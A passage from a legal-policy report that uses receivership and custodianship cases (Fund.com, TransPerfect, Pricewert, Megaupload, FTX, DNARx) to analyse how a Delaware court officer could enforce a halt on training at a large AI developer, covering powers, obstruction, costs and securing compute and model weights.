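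At first he did the job well and recovered money that another company owed Fund.com. Then he began transferring the money to himself. In October 2018 he persuaded the court to end the liquidation and let the company operate again as an investment vehicle, without mentioning that he had already taken $441,000. The court required him to hold a stockholders' meeting, but he never held one. Over the following winter he moved another $1.65 million to his own account and spent about $348,000 of it on a ring and a pair of earrings.

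The court found out because Lyn Goldberg, a stockholder and former federal prosecutor, wrote to it in December 2021. Laster appointed a special magistrate to investigate. Braziel sent the magistrate doctored bank statements, one showing a balance of about $2.16 million in an account that held about $25,000. The magistrate then demanded records from the bank. In July 2024 Laster removed Braziel and ordered him to repay $1,945,063.99 immediately. The next receiver settled with him, and DailyDAC's *Notice of Distribution by Fund.com Inc* records that $4 million of the proceeds started going to stockholders in December 2025.

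About four years passed between Braziel's first withdrawals and Goldberg's letter, and it took another two and a half to remove him. Laster admits that when a receivership has no opposing side, the court depends heavily on the receiver's good faith. An officer at a large AI developer would have plenty of opponents, but most would be watching for excessive strictness. An officer who quietly let a forbidden run continue, perhaps in return for a later job, would please the executives and could send the judge reassuring reports for months. The judge would therefore want computing records directly from the cloud companies, just as the magistrate needed them directly from the bank.

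Whom the court appoints also matters. Herrmann required Emtrol's custodian to be strictly impartial, and Samaha notes that this excluded anyone who owned the company's stock or was owed money by it. An applicant's own nominee, such as Braziel, is a risky choice. A well-known campaigner for a pause or a former employee who still held shares would also face a challenge.

The judge, not the company, can replace a court officer. Emtrol's custodian would also have had to leave if every stockholder had asked the court to discharge him, but that would never happen at a company with publicly traded shares. Opponents may sue the officer in another court. TransPerfect and Shawe sued their custodian in Nevada over his fees, and the Delaware Court of Chancery held them in contempt because its order required such disputes to be brought in Delaware. An officer at a developer based in California would need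 an order with the same requirement.

### A receiver who enforces an order

A receiver appointed under section 322 avoids most of these difficulties. His task is to make the company obey the order it has broken, so he does not have to reconcile a halt with an instruction to continue the business.

| | Custodian for a deadlock | Section 322 receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Default task | Continue the business | None in the section; in practice, secure obedience to the broken order |
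| Basis for stopping training | A power in the appointing order, or his own business judgment | The order the company disobeyed |
| Whether he can let training resume | Yes, if the appointing order leaves the decision to him | No, unless the judge changes the order |
| Main legal objection | Suspending the main activity is not continuing the business | The judge should have tried a milder measure first |

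The receiver is also less free to reverse a halt. A custodian who stopped a training run in March might decide in June, after a competitor released a better model, that the company's interests now required training. A receiver could not do that, however much money the company was losing. He would have some discretion over how to carry out the order, such as which jobs to shut down first, but a judge would decide for herself what the order prohibited.

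If a company's board is deadlocked, a stockholder could ask the court to appoint a custodian and also to issue an injunction against training. The injunction would bind the custodian and everyone else acting for the company. The custodian could run the rest of the business as he thought best, but would have to go back to the judge before anyone started another forbidden training run.

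## The TransPerfect custodianship, 2014 to the present

TransPerfect, a translation business, is the nearest Delaware precedent for giving an outsider authority over a large, healthy company against an owner's will. A custodian sat on its board for almost three years and sold it to one of its two founders. That founder kept fighting the custodian in court long after the sale, but the courts backed the custodian at almost every stage. However, the custodian's job was to keep the company running until a buyer took over, and he never had to shut down any part of it.

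### Two founders who could not agree

Elizabeth Elting and Philip Shawe started TransPerfect in 1992 in a dormitory room at New York University. They got engaged in 1996, and she broke it off the next year. By the time they went to court, the company had 92 offices, more than 3,500 full-time employees and a network of over 10,000 translators, editors and proofreaders, according to Chancellor Bouchard's 2015 opinion in *In re Shawe & Elting LLC*. Revenue had risen every year from $199 million in 2008 to $471 million in 2014. The company made a profit of $79.8 million that year and had no debt.

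Elting owned 50% of the shares, Shawe 49% and his mother Shirley 1%. Bouchard found that Shawe treated his mother's share as his own, so in practice the company had two equal owners. Elting and Shawe were also its only directors and its joint chief executives. The bylaws provided for a third director, but nobody had ever filled the seat. The founders had also never agreed on terms for one to buy out the other.

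From late 2012, Shawe and Elting regularly blocked each other's proposals to get something in return, which Shawe called "mutual hostaging". In October 2012 he wanted a small office in Montpellier, France, and Elting had doubts. She gave in after he emailed her that all the company's accounts were frozen and that he would start dismantling the company that day. The next month she threatened to stop paying the company's lawyers in a patent case unless he approved a payout to the owners within two minutes. Shawe later secretly hired staff and, according to findings that Seitz repeats, falsified company records to avoid her review.

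### The petition and the trial

On 23 May 2014, Elting asked the Court of Chancery to appoint a custodian to sell the company. The court declined to appoint an interim custodian that December, but that month the stockholders formally agreed that they were unable to elect directors, which satisfied the first ground for appointing a custodian under section 226. The trial ended in early March 2015.

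On 9 March, before deciding the case, Bouchard appointed Robert Pincus, a corporate partner at the law firm Skadden, as custodian for the sole purpose of mediating between the founders. The mediation failed, and on 13 August Bouchard issued his decision. He considered three options:

- **Do nothing.** Elting could then escape only by selling her half, and Bouchard doubted that anyone would pay a fair price to become Shawe's partner.
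- **Appoint a permanent tie-breaker.** This was the option he rejected as "essentially perpetual oversight".
- **Sell the company.** He called this a last resort and chose it.

However, Bouchard also made Pincus a third director until the sale, so he accepted a temporary tie-breaker and objected to one with no end date. When the case reached the Delaware Supreme Court, Seitz further objected that a "constant monitor and tie-breaker" would be expensive and very intrusive, and would make it harder for the company to respond to new opportunities. An AI developer could say the same of an officer who had to approve its training runs.

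Shawe also tampered with the evidence. He deleted about 19,000 files from his laptop the day before he was due to hand it over for court-ordered copying. Bouchard found that he had secretly accessed Elting's computer remotely at least 44 times, obtained about 12,000 of her confidential messages with her lawyers, and repeatedly lied under oath to cover up parts of this. In July 2016 the judge ordered him to pay about $7.1 million of her legal fees. An executive at an AI developer could probably access its training logs remotely too, so a judge who expected resistance would want someone to copy them before the company learned that a court-appointed officer was coming.

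### What Pincus controlled and what the founders kept

Under the August 2015 order, Pincus could vote as a director whenever Shawe and Elting disagreed on a matter he considered significant to managing the company. He had to report to the court every 30 days.

The founders were still chief executives when the Supreme Court ruled in February 2017. At the time of the trial, Elting ran five of the company's production divisions and Shawe ran eighteen, with each group bringing in about the same revenue. They shared responsibility for departments such as accounting, sales and IT. The order gave Pincus a seat on the board that oversaw these departments but did not make him anyone's manager.

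The custodian also had no vote on anything the founders agreed about. A custodian with the same powers at an AI developer could settle a dispute between two directors over a training run, but could not stop a run that both of them wanted.

Pincus could bring in his own people, though. According to *In re TransPerfect Global, Inc* (Bouchard, 2018), the decision approving the sale, he hired the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal for financial and operational services, and one of its employees became the company's corporate development officer. He also hired Grant Thornton to audit the accounts, and later a law firm to defend the company against two lawsuits by Shawe's mother. A custodian at an AI developer would need engineers more than auditors, but could probably hire them the same way if the court's order let him retain advisers.

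His power over the sale was much wider. The sale order of July 2016 gave him "full and exclusive authority" to run the sale and choose the winning bidder, and he could sign the contract on behalf of the owners. He or either side could ask the court to punish any director, officer, stockholder, employee or consultant who impeded the sale or failed to cooperate with him. Such a clause would be as useful in an order to halt training, because it would cover engineers as well as executives.

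Pincus was custodian for six years, but he had real power over the company for less than half of that time.

| Period | Length | Pincus's role |
|---|---|---|
| May 2014 to March 2015 | 9½ months | None; the case was on its way to trial |
| March to August 2015 | 5 months | Mediator |
| August 2015 to May 2018 | 2 years 9 months | Third director, and in charge of the sale |
| May 2018 to April 2021 | 2 years 11 months | Custodian for leftover tasks, with no seat on the board |
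| April 2021 to June 2025 | 4 years 2 months | Former custodian, defending himself and his fees |

TransPerfect's revenue reached a record $615 million in 2017, according to Slator, about 31% more than in 2014, although Shawe had told the court that a custodian with a role in management could do grave damage to the business. Growth slowed from an average of about 15% a year between 2008 and 2014 to about 9% a year after that. The custodianship may have contributed to the slowdown, but so may the feud, and large companies usually find it harder to keep growing at 15%.

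These figures should give little reassurance to an AI developer facing a halt, because Pincus left the company's revenue-producing work alone. An officer who stopped training would interfere with the work on which the developer's future revenue depends.

### The sale

In February 2016 Pincus gave the court five ways to separate the founders: divide the business between them, list the shares on a stock exchange, have one founder buy out the other, hold an ordinary auction, or hold a modified auction. He recommended the modified auction, in which outsiders and each founder, alone or with partners, could bid. Bouchard accepted the recommendation over Shawe's objections.

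Pincus asked for the power to stop a founder who sold out from competing with the company or poaching its staff, which would have raised the sale price. Bouchard refused because the founders might not have been under any such restriction before, and the point was to sell the company as it was. He said he would consider restrictions later if a founder misbehaved during the sale. A court might take the same view of an AI developer's researchers. If they left during a halt to train models elsewhere, the officer could probably stop them only if their contracts already prohibited it, and California generally refuses to enforce promises not to compete.

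Shawe's side resisted mostly through lawsuits. In April and May 2016, he and his mother sued Elting's lawyer, financial adviser and husband in New York. Eight days after the sale order, a TransPerfect employee who worked only with Shawe sued Pincus and Bouchard in federal court, claiming that the order chilled his constitutional rights. In 2017, the Shawes sued Pincus in federal court in Delaware, and Shawe sued him again in New York.

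Shawe also sued Elting's Delaware lawyers that year. A federal judge found that he had sued to harass them and ordered him and his own lawyer each to pay half of the defendants' legal fees. In a later decision about Pincus's fees, *In re TransPerfect Global, Inc*, Bouchard (2021) adds that the employee who had sued him also founded Citizens for a Pro-Business Delaware, a campaign group that ran advertisements against the cost of the custodianship. Shawe's lawyer denied any connection between Shawe and the group.

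None of this prevented the sale, but the auction did not begin until March 2017, a month after the Supreme Court upheld the sale order and 19 months after Bouchard decided that the company should be sold. Pincus, however, had been a director since August 2015 and kept his vote during the appeal. Someone seeking a halt at an AI developer would also want it to take effect as soon as the judge signs the order, because a developer could train several models in 19 months.

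Pincus and his advisers approached about 97 possible buyers, and 65 of them signed confidentiality agreements. After three formal rounds, the last three bidders were H.I.G., a private equity firm that owned TransPerfect's main competitor; a group that Elting had joined, led by the investment firm Blackstone; and Shawe. On 15 November 2017 H.I.G. valued the company at $925 million, Blackstone at $740 million and Shawe at $710 million. Pincus told Shawe the next day that he had higher bids, one of them substantially higher, and Shawe raised his offer to $770 million. They signed a deal on 19 November, and Shawe agreed to pay Elting $385 million for her half.

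Shawe won despite a lower headline price, partly because H.I.G.'s figure included a promise to pay $125 million later, and the sale order let the owners refuse anything but cash and marketable securities. Pincus also preferred Shawe's terms and expected him to keep virtually all the employees. H.I.G. then made another offer that would have given Elting about $7.5 million more after tax. She asked Bouchard to reject the deal with Shawe, but he approved it on 15 February 2018. The Supreme Court affirmed his decision on 3 May, and the sale closed on 7 May.

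The founder who had fought the sale hardest came to own 99% of the company and became its only chief executive. Elting had asked in 2015 for an order barring him from bidding, but Bouchard had refused because he considered it "unduly punitive". If a custodianship at an AI developer ended in an auction, the executives who had broken the halt could presumably bid too.

An auction also exposes a company's secrets to bidders. TransPerfect later sued H.I.G. for more than $300 million, alleging that H.I.G. had used confidential information from the sale process to compete unfairly. Bidders for an AI developer would probably be its rivals, and they would want to examine its training methods.

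### Nevada, contempt and the 2022 appeal

After the sale, Pincus left the board but stayed on as custodian to deal with old tax returns and other remaining work. For about a year, nobody objected to his bills. Then the sale led to two lawsuits, one by TransPerfect against H.I.G. and one by an adviser who said Shawe had not paid him. Pincus was not a party to either, but he had to preserve documents and respond to a subpoena. He charged the company $65,203.85 for this work, and the court approved the charge in June and July 2019 without objection from TransPerfect.

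TransPerfect, which had moved its legal home to Nevada the year before, did not pay. In August it sued Pincus in a Nevada court for damages and a ruling that it owed him nothing. But the order approving the sale had reserved all such disputes for the Court of Chancery. On 17 October Bouchard held TransPerfect and Shawe in contempt and set a fine of $30,000 a day from 22 October if the Nevada case was still going. TransPerfect dropped the case on 21 October.

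The $7.1 million sanction had been much less effective. A New York judge who dismissed three of the Shawes' lawsuits in 2017 remarked that it did not seem to have deterred Shawe much. That sanction was for past conduct, so he could not reduce it by behaving better. The daily fine was for a specific act that TransPerfect could undo in an afternoon, and within three days it would have exceeded the disputed bill. This fits Laster's rule that a daily fine should exceed what the company gains by disobeying. It also suggests that an order to an AI developer should name a job to stop and a deadline for stopping it.

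TransPerfect and Shawe then tried five times to appeal before Bouchard had determined how much they owed. Seven months of mediation produced no settlement. Bouchard discharged Pincus on 14 April 2021 and ruled on his outstanding fees on 30 April in a 135-page opinion. He blamed most of the bill on TransPerfect and Shawe, who had objected to virtually every entry in it.

In June 2022 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the discharge, the fees and the contempt finding against TransPerfect, but reversed the finding against Shawe. Justice Traynor (2022), in *Transperfect Global, Inc. v. Pincus*, explained that Shawe's 99% ownership of the company was not enough to hold him in contempt, since he was not a plaintiff in Nevada and Bouchard had not specifically found him responsible for what the company did.

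An AI developer's chief executive could use the same defence, and he would probably own far less than 99%. A judge who wants to fine or jail him for a forbidden training run will need evidence that he ordered it or knowingly let it continue. Someone seeking a halt should therefore ask for an order that names the executives and requires one of them to approve every large run in writing, because otherwise the court may hold only the company in contempt.

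Traynor also rejected an argument that the discharge order conflicted with the sale contract by giving Pincus too much protection. He saw no conflict, and added that a contract cannot limit in advance the court's authority to manage a custodianship. The second point would help a court-appointed officer at an AI developer that had signed contracts meant to restrict what a future custodian could do.

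### Where the litigation stands

The dispute continued in three courts in November 2022. TransPerfect and Shawe asked the US Supreme Court to review the contempt finding, arguing that it burdened the company's constitutional right to petition a court. In Delaware, they tried to end a $5 million escrow fund, which the parties had set aside from the sale price mainly to pay Pincus's bills. The Delaware Supreme Court kept the fund in place in *TransPerfect Global, Inc. v. Pincus* (2022) because less than a year had passed since the last claims against Pincus ended.

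In a third, new case, Shawe's holding company sued Pincus and Credit Suisse, which had advised on the auction, for securities fraud. Law360's *Transperfect Holdings, LLC v. Pincus et al* reports the allegation that they misled Shawe into paying an extra $70 million when he already had the highest bid. The holding company relied on an email it had obtained in 2021, in which H.I.G.'s adviser wrote that Pincus had given "zero credit" for conditional payments and had considered H.I.G.'s bid about $50 million lower than Shawe's.

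A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024 because it was filed too late, and the federal appeals court affirmed the dismissal on 17 June 2025. Judge Matey (2025), in *Transperfect Holdings LLC v. Robert Pincus*, pointed to court papers from early 2018 in which Shawe defended the sale against Elting. Shawe had argued that his offer was about as good as H.I.G.'s in money and far better in its other terms. He therefore knew the relevant facts more than two years before he sued. The court did not decide whether Pincus had misled him.

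That appears to be the latest ruling, with nothing further from 2026. It came 11 years after Elting's petition and seven years after the sale.

### What it cost

There is no reliable total for the custodianship. The courts set or recorded some of the costs, and other figures come only from TransPerfect.

| Cost | Amount | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Both founders' spending on the case over 20 months, to July 2016 | About $27 million | Court of Chancery |
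| Shawe's sanction for tampering with evidence and lying | About $7.1 million | Court of Chancery |
| Pincus and his advisers, May 2019 to December 2020 | $3,242,251 | Court of Chancery, upheld on appeal |
| The whole custodianship, to November 2021 | "Well over" $50 million | TransPerfect |

The $3,242,251 was about 84% of what Pincus had first asked for. About $1.15 million of it was for the Nevada case and the contempt motion, and after the 2022 appeal only the company was liable for that part. TransPerfect missed the 7 May 2021 deadline and paid in September, after Pincus filed another contempt motion.

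Shawe made the claim of more than $50 million in a press release by TransPerfect (2021). The figure presumably includes the $3.2 million, so the two should not be added. Shawe also complained that Pincus and Skadden had billed the company more than $3.4 million in 2021 without providing any services that year. Most of that sum was probably the April award, which paid for work done in 2019 and 2020.

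Even $50 million would be about 6.5% of the company's $770 million valuation in the sale. It would cover about six hours of the computing payments Anthropic owes in the first year of its commitments. An AI developer could therefore easily afford a custodian, but it could also afford a much bigger legal campaign than Shawe's.

### How far it is a precedent for a halt

Someone seeking a halt could cite TransPerfect to show that the Court of Chancery will take a drastic step against a profitable company even without precedent. Bloomberg Law's *TransPerfect Loses Appeals in Delaware After Taking Case Federal* describes the rulings as the first of their kind, because the court ordered the sale of a company that was still profitable purely over a management deadlock. Justice Valihura, dissenting from Seitz's opinion, similarly noted that nobody had found an earlier case under section 226 in which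 a court ordered a sale over a stockholder's objection. The majority replied that Delaware courts had often sold profitable companies under a neighbouring section for joint ventures with two equal owners, and that TransPerfect was effectively such a venture.

The case also shows that an officer can withstand years of personal attack. Shawe, his mother, his companies or his employee sued Pincus at least five times and Bouchard twice. Pincus could endure the lawsuits because the court had given him immunity and ordered the company to pay his defence costs within 15 days of receiving a bill. A custodian at an AI developer would need at least that much protection, and few qualified people would accept the job without it.

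But the court overrode only one of TransPerfect's owners, and it did so at the request of the other, Elting, who owned half the company, helped to run it and could testify about its internal affairs. If the founders, investors and directors of an AI developer all want to train, the person asking for a halt may be a stockholder with one share and no inside knowledge. That stockholder would have neither the deadlock that allowed the court to appoint Pincus nor a witness like Elting.

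Pincus also needed far less cooperation than an officer enforcing a halt would. Translators kept working while the owners fought in court, and Shawe had good reason to keep his divisions healthy because he hoped to own them. At an AI developer under a halt, the most committed staff would have to stop the work they joined to do, and any engineer with the right password could restart that work. TransPerfect came closest to a freeze with Shawe's email about the bank accounts, two years before the court appointed a custodian.

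The sale gave Bouchard a way to end the court's involvement, although it took much longer than he had hoped. A halt would offer no such exit, so the judge would have to be willing to keep an officer in place for as long as the halt lasted. Pincus's two years and nine months on the board suggest that a Delaware court can tolerate a long appointment if it expects it to end.

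## Court officers who have taken over or shut down computing systems

Four cases come closer to a freeze than TransPerfect, where Robert Pincus never had to turn off a computer. At the internet host Pricewert and the file-sharing site Megaupload, the authorities took servers out of use. At the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the biotechnology company DNARx, an outsider had to get digital property or data away from insiders. None of the four was a solvent company with thousands of staff, so they are only a rough guide to what would happen at a large AI developer.

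| Case | Who took control | What they controlled | How long it took | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pricewert, 2009 | Its data centres, then a receiver | Servers at three sites; later the whole company | 3 days at most to disconnect; 10 months to an order to sell | $25,000 at first, then a shortfall of about $31,000 |
| Megaupload, 2012 | Nobody; the host kept the machines | 1,103 servers | Still in storage after 3½ years | $9,000 a day, later $5,760 a month |
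| FTX, 2022 | A new chief executive | The whole group | One night for legal control; months to find the assets | Not stated |
| DNARx, 2023 | A receiver | Documents and scientific data | 9 months, without full success | Not stated |

### Switching machines off through their hosts

Pricewert, whose operators were abroad, traded as 3FN and hosted its customers' websites on servers in other companies' data centres. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused it of knowingly hosting child pornography, spyware and the control servers for networks of hijacked computers.

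On 2 June 2009 a federal judge in San Jose, Ronald Whyte, acted without hearing from Pricewert, because the company would probably have moved the material or warned its customers. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Ex Parte Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause* (2009) required each data centre to take at least three steps without telling Pricewert:

1. Disconnect its machines from the internet and all other networks.
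2. Secure the area around them.
3. Suspend any access passes issued to its staff.

The companies that connected Pricewert to the internet also had to cut it off, and FTC agents could enter the data centres to check. The order's prohibitions would also apply to any data centre that kept serving Pricewert after receiving the order.

The data centres complied, and Pricewert's machines at three sites in San Jose went offline without anyone needing a password or help from the company. By 5 June Whyte was already dealing with complaints from Pricewert's customers, so the shutdown took three days at most.

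This is the most encouraging precedent for someone who wants to halt an AI developer, because most of Anthropic's chips are in buildings that other companies run. But unlike a website, a training run can continue without an internet connection as long as the chips can reach each other and the stored data. To stop training, a court would have to order the hosts to stop the jobs or cut the power.

It would also have to reach more companies, because Anthropic rents from several suppliers, and separate firms own some of the chips. Such arrangements are common. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Emerging Litigation Risks in Financing AI Data Centers Boom* (2026), technology companies moved more than $120 billion of data centre spending off their balance sheets in under two years. An applicant would need a list of every site, and the developer might be the only one who has it.

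Pricewert was probably not an important customer of its data centres. Anthropic is a huge customer of Google and Amazon, which also own part of it, so the two companies might read an order narrowly or ask the judge to change it.

The FTC also had an advantage over a stockholder because federal agencies don't have to provide security, which is money set aside to compensate the other side if a temporary order turns out to be wrong. Private applicants usually do, and the Court of Chancery has a similar rule. If a halt on training would cost Anthropic about $141 million a day in idle machines, as estimated earlier, a judge could ask for more security than most stockholders could raise. A stockholder could avoid this by waiting for a final judgment, but by then the developer might have finished the model.

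### Sorting the permitted work from the forbidden

The shutdown also took down the websites of customers who had done nothing wrong. One of them, Suren Ter-Saakov, said the outage was costing his businesses thousands of dollars a day. More than 20 customers and other outsiders wrote to the court asking for their data.

On 15 June, at the FTC's suggestion, Whyte appointed a California firm, Robb Evans & Associates, as temporary receiver. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Appointing Temporary Receiver* (2009) gave the firm control of Pricewert's servers but not the company, and the FTC advanced $25,000 for its work. The firm had to give customers copies of their data without releasing anything harmful. Each customer had to certify that the data was lawfully theirs and they had no other copy, and agree to pay for the copying. If the firm found illegal material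 on a machine, it had to stop working on that machine at once.

Pricewert had 24 hours to answer any request for passwords or server locations. A man who called himself its representative had promised to cooperate, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Motions for Default Judgment and for Appointment of Liquidating Receiver* (2010) records that the company never did. The receiver received 59 claims, the last on 7 July 2009. By mid-January 2010, all but three claimants seemed to have their data. The receivership was $30,898.79 short at the end of October, so it had probably cost at least $56,000 by then, including the FTC's advance.

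The data centres needed at most three days to disconnect everything, but the receiver needed weeks or months to deal with 59 customers. If a court froze all of a large AI developer's computing, thousands of businesses might complain on the first day, and some of them might be hospitals. The judge would face heavy pressure to let inference resume. The officer would then have to separate inference from training, which is harder than checking a customer's files for viruses because new computing jobs start all the time, while files stay the same during the check.

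In January 2010 Whyte doubted that he could put a receiver in charge of Pricewert itself rather than its equipment. By April he was willing to, because he was also entering a money judgment and someone had to collect it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Appointing Liquidating Receiver and Entering Permanent Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2010) let the receiver remove any director or employee and sell the servers after permanently deleting their data. In its announcement of the shutdown, the FTC put the judgment at $1.08 million, half what it had originally asked for.

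The servers-only receivership is the better model for a halt. A receiver with custody of the machines can keep them off without managing the company's money, products or staff. An applicant in Delaware could also present it as a modest request, which would help under the least-power rule. But it works best when everything on the machines has to stop, because if inference continues, the receiver becomes responsible for the developer's main source of income.

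### Who pays for idle machines

In the Megaupload case, a court took machines out of use and put nobody in charge of them. On 19 January 2012, US agents with a search warrant seized Megaupload's servers at a Virginia data centre used by its host, Carpathia. They copied some of the data but left the machines there. Eight days later, federal prosecutors MacBride and Prabhu (2012) wrote that the government no longer had custody of the servers and the hosting companies might start deleting the contents on 2 February.

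Carpathia Hosting's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Emergency Motion for Protective Order* (2012) explains why the company did not simply delete everything. It had 1,103 servers holding about 25 petabytes of data, and several parties had an interest in them:

- Megaupload wanted the data for its defence and its customers.
- The government objected to giving Megaupload the servers, but would not take them itself.
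- The film studios wanted the data preserved so that they could sue, and also objected to giving it to Megaupload.
- The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wanted innocent users to get their files back.

Carpathia owned the hardware but could not read the data, so it could only erase the files. Keeping the servers powered and connected in a rented data centre cost it more than $9,000 a day. At that rate, it would have spent more than the servers' $1.25 million book value in less than five months. It was moving the servers to its own building, which would cost $65,000 for transport and then more than $37,000 a month.

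At a hearing in April 2012 the judge told the parties to negotiate, but they never reached an agreement. Three years later QTS, a data centre company that had bought Carpathia, asked the court for permission to dispose of the servers. QTS's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Renewed Motion for Protective Order* (2015) puts the cost at about $5,760 a month by then, and says nobody had used the servers in any litigation since March 2012.

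The court had still not decided in 2016, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Aging Hardware Could Corrupt Evidence in Megaupload Case*. By then the film and record industries wanted data at another host, Cogent, to be either subpoenaed or copied and preserved by a court-appointed third party. They had good reason to ask, because Cogent had warned that several of its drives were unreadable, according to TorrentFreak's *Megaupload Hard Drives Are Unreadable, Hosting Company Warns*.

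If a court locks away a developer's model weights until a model passes a safety test, somebody would have to check the copies and replace failing drives, possibly for years. The judge should say who does this and who pays.

A solvent developer would pay its own bills, so its hosts would not have to cover the cost as Carpathia did. But Anthropic's $141 million a day is more than 15,000 times what Carpathia paid, and most of it is rent and minimum payments, which do not fall when the computers are turned off. Carpathia's monthly cost fell by about 98% between early 2012 and 2015. Anthropic could not cut its costs by nearly that much by putting its computers in storage unless it could also get out of its contracts.

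NFN8, a cryptocurrency miner, filed for bankruptcy in Texas in early 2026 after a data centre fire. It leased some of its machines from investors. Oladimeji (2026), in *Cryptominer NFN8 Files for Bankruptcy after Data Center Fire and Bitcoin Slump*, reports that the company kept paying for leased machines that still worked at other sites but suspended payments for stranded ones unless the owner objected. A developer short of cash during a halt might similarly try to stop paying for the chips it could not use, so the owners of those chips might be the first to go unpaid.

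### Insiders who hold the keys

Pricewert's hosts could disconnect its machines without its passwords, but cryptocurrency has no host that can cut off access. Anyone with a wallet's private key can move the money in it.

*Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions* (Ray, 2022) describes how Ray took over FTX at about 4:30 a.m. on 11 November 2022, when its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, agreed to resign. No court appointed Ray, but he received all the company's powers, and he first used them to authorise its bankruptcy filing. He had more than 40 years' experience, including at Enron after its collapse. He brought in lawyers, investigators, security specialists and the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, which Pincus had also used.

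That day somebody began unauthorised transfers of at least $372 million out of FTX while Ray's team was moving whatever it could reach into new offline wallets. Six days later, the team had secured about $740 million. Ray believed that other wallets, which the founders had not identified, also held company assets. FTX had used an unsecured group email account as the master login for private keys and other sensitive data. Outsiders or former insiders were also trying to get into its data stores, and Ray needed the court's help to reach the data safely.

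In April 2023 the new management published a report on what had gone wrong. According to The Block, it described how keys to more than $100 million of cryptocurrency were stored unencrypted on a server, and how numerous employees could reach keys controlling billions of dollars. Many keys had no backup, so losing one would have meant losing the money. By then the new managers had had full legal control of the company for five months. According to CoinGeek, they had secured over $1.4 billion and were still trying to recover another $1.7 billion they had identified.

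A large AI developer should be easier to take over than FTX in some ways. FTX could not produce a full list of its employees or bank accounts, while a publicly traded company has audited accounts and a proper payroll. Its systems probably also record who has access to what.

Model weights are harder to secure than cryptocurrency in one respect, though. Stolen coins leave the wallet in a transfer that anyone can see on a public ledger, but a thief can copy weights and leave the originals in place. An officer might think he had everything under control while a copy was already on a server abroad. The thief would still need a lot of chips to train the model further, so a hosting company could stop some uses of the copy, but only if it knew what the customer was running.

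Surprise also mattered. Ray took over within hours of the founder's resignation and still lost hundreds of millions of dollars. A court would usually appoint a receiver for a company that disobeys an order only after a hearing or two, so anyone planning to take a copy of the weights would have weeks to do it. A judge worried about this could follow the Pricewert order and have the hosts suspend particular people's logins before the appointment becomes public.

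FTX's executives in the Bahamas also caused a dispute over which country's courts had jurisdiction. A local regulator froze the assets of a Bahamian subsidiary on 10 November, and a court there appointed its own liquidator to run it. Bankman-Fried, who no longer ran FTX, told a reporter that he wanted to "win a jurisdictional battle vs. Delaware". If an AI developer had subsidiaries or data centres abroad, someone could similarly argue on its behalf that a foreign court had jurisdiction, and a court-appointed officer might have to negotiate with that court before taking control of the machines there.

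### A receiver whom the company ignored

The insiders at DNARx treated a court-appointed receiver much as they had treated the court. Christopher Kaufman, an investor who had also lent the company money, sued in Delaware in late 2022 to see its records. The Court of Chancery's *Post-Trial Order Entering Sanctions*, which Chancellor McCormick issued in December 2023, lists what the company did instead of producing them.

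On 1 March 2023 Debs, who gave the orders at DNARx, told employees to remove all critical materials from its laboratories in San Francisco and Richmond, Virginia. He wrote that by the time Kaufman's lawyers got in, "there will be no one and nothing there". An employee moved the contents of the California laboratory to a self-storage unit, and the company killed all its laboratory animals. Three weeks later the court appointed Thad Bracegirdle, a Delaware lawyer, as receiver.

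DNARx missed the 31 March deadline to produce everything. It then missed Bracegirdle's deadline in May, an extended one in July and another in October. It misinformed him about which documents it had produced, failed to run the searches he asked for, and told people who worked with it to ignore him. In September McCormick warned that she would dissolve the company unless it paid Kaufman's legal fees by 15 December. It didn't pay, and she dissolved it on 29 December, by which time it had already run out of cash.

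McCormick thought Bracegirdle had done "an exemplary job under the circumstances", so a better receiver would probably not have changed much. Bracegirdle had been appointed to obtain information, but the people who had it would not give it to him. The court appointed him about five months after the lawsuit began, far sooner than it acted against EpicentRx, but the most important material had left the laboratories before he arrived.

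Open defiance on the scale of DNARx's is unlikely at a large developer. DNARx was a small LLC with little left to lose, whereas a large developer has a general counsel, outside auditors and a share price. Many of its employees would refuse to hide evidence from a court, and engineers who hid it could face contempt themselves.

Quieter obstruction is more plausible. Staff could give an officer an incomplete list of data centres, mislabel a training job, or take two weeks to answer a question that needs an hour. An officer who relied on them for all his information would have trouble proving the obstruction. DNARx gave Bracegirdle inaccurate reports for months before the court addressed the inaccuracies.

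Sincere belief could make the resistance worse. Debs threatened to publish accusations that Kaufman's lawyers were complicit in millions of deaths, and said under oath that he had let the company violate a court order because he had higher priorities. An AI executive who thinks the next model will cure diseases, or that a less careful rival will build it first, could justify similar conduct to himself.

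McCormick's last resort, dissolution, would also work badly against an AI developer, because it would put the model weights up for sale.

### Keeping the machines working

A court officer who only has to keep machines off needs guards, cooperative hosts and a few technicians, but keeping part of a large computing site working requires most of the people who already run it.

Lenders who finance AI chips may also have to decide whether to take over a computing system. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) describes a $5 billion loan to xAI. If xAI defaults, the lenders can take over Colossus, its 200,000-chip site near Memphis, and rent it to other AI companies. McNulty questions whether they would want to, because the site's value depends on how well it is running and on whether the team that knows its quirks has stayed.

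Roughly 9% of chips of this kind fail each year, a figure McNulty traces to a technical report by Meta. At Colossus that would be about 18,000 chips a year, or 50 a day. During a complete freeze, an officer could leave the broken chips until the halt ended. If customers were still using the models, the officer would need engineers to find and work around failures every day, and those engineers would also know how to start a training run.

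This may be one reason creditors of computing companies often leave the existing managers in place. Law360's *Crypto Miner Poolin Hits Ch. 11 After China Ban, Market Slump* reports that the cryptocurrency miner Poolin filed for bankruptcy in New Jersey in July 2026 with more than $173 million in liabilities. Nobody had asked the court for a trustee by 27 July, according to ElevenFlo's *Poolin Technology Files Chapter 11, Lines Up $52M Sale to Thor CALAP* (2026).

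Mining is also much simpler than training. Each machine repeats the same kind of calculation, so the owner can unplug one without disrupting the others. A large training run depends on thousands of chips working together and on software the developer's own staff wrote. A court officer would probably have to keep many of those staff on and have someone else monitor their work.

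## What running or freezing an AI developer's compute would require

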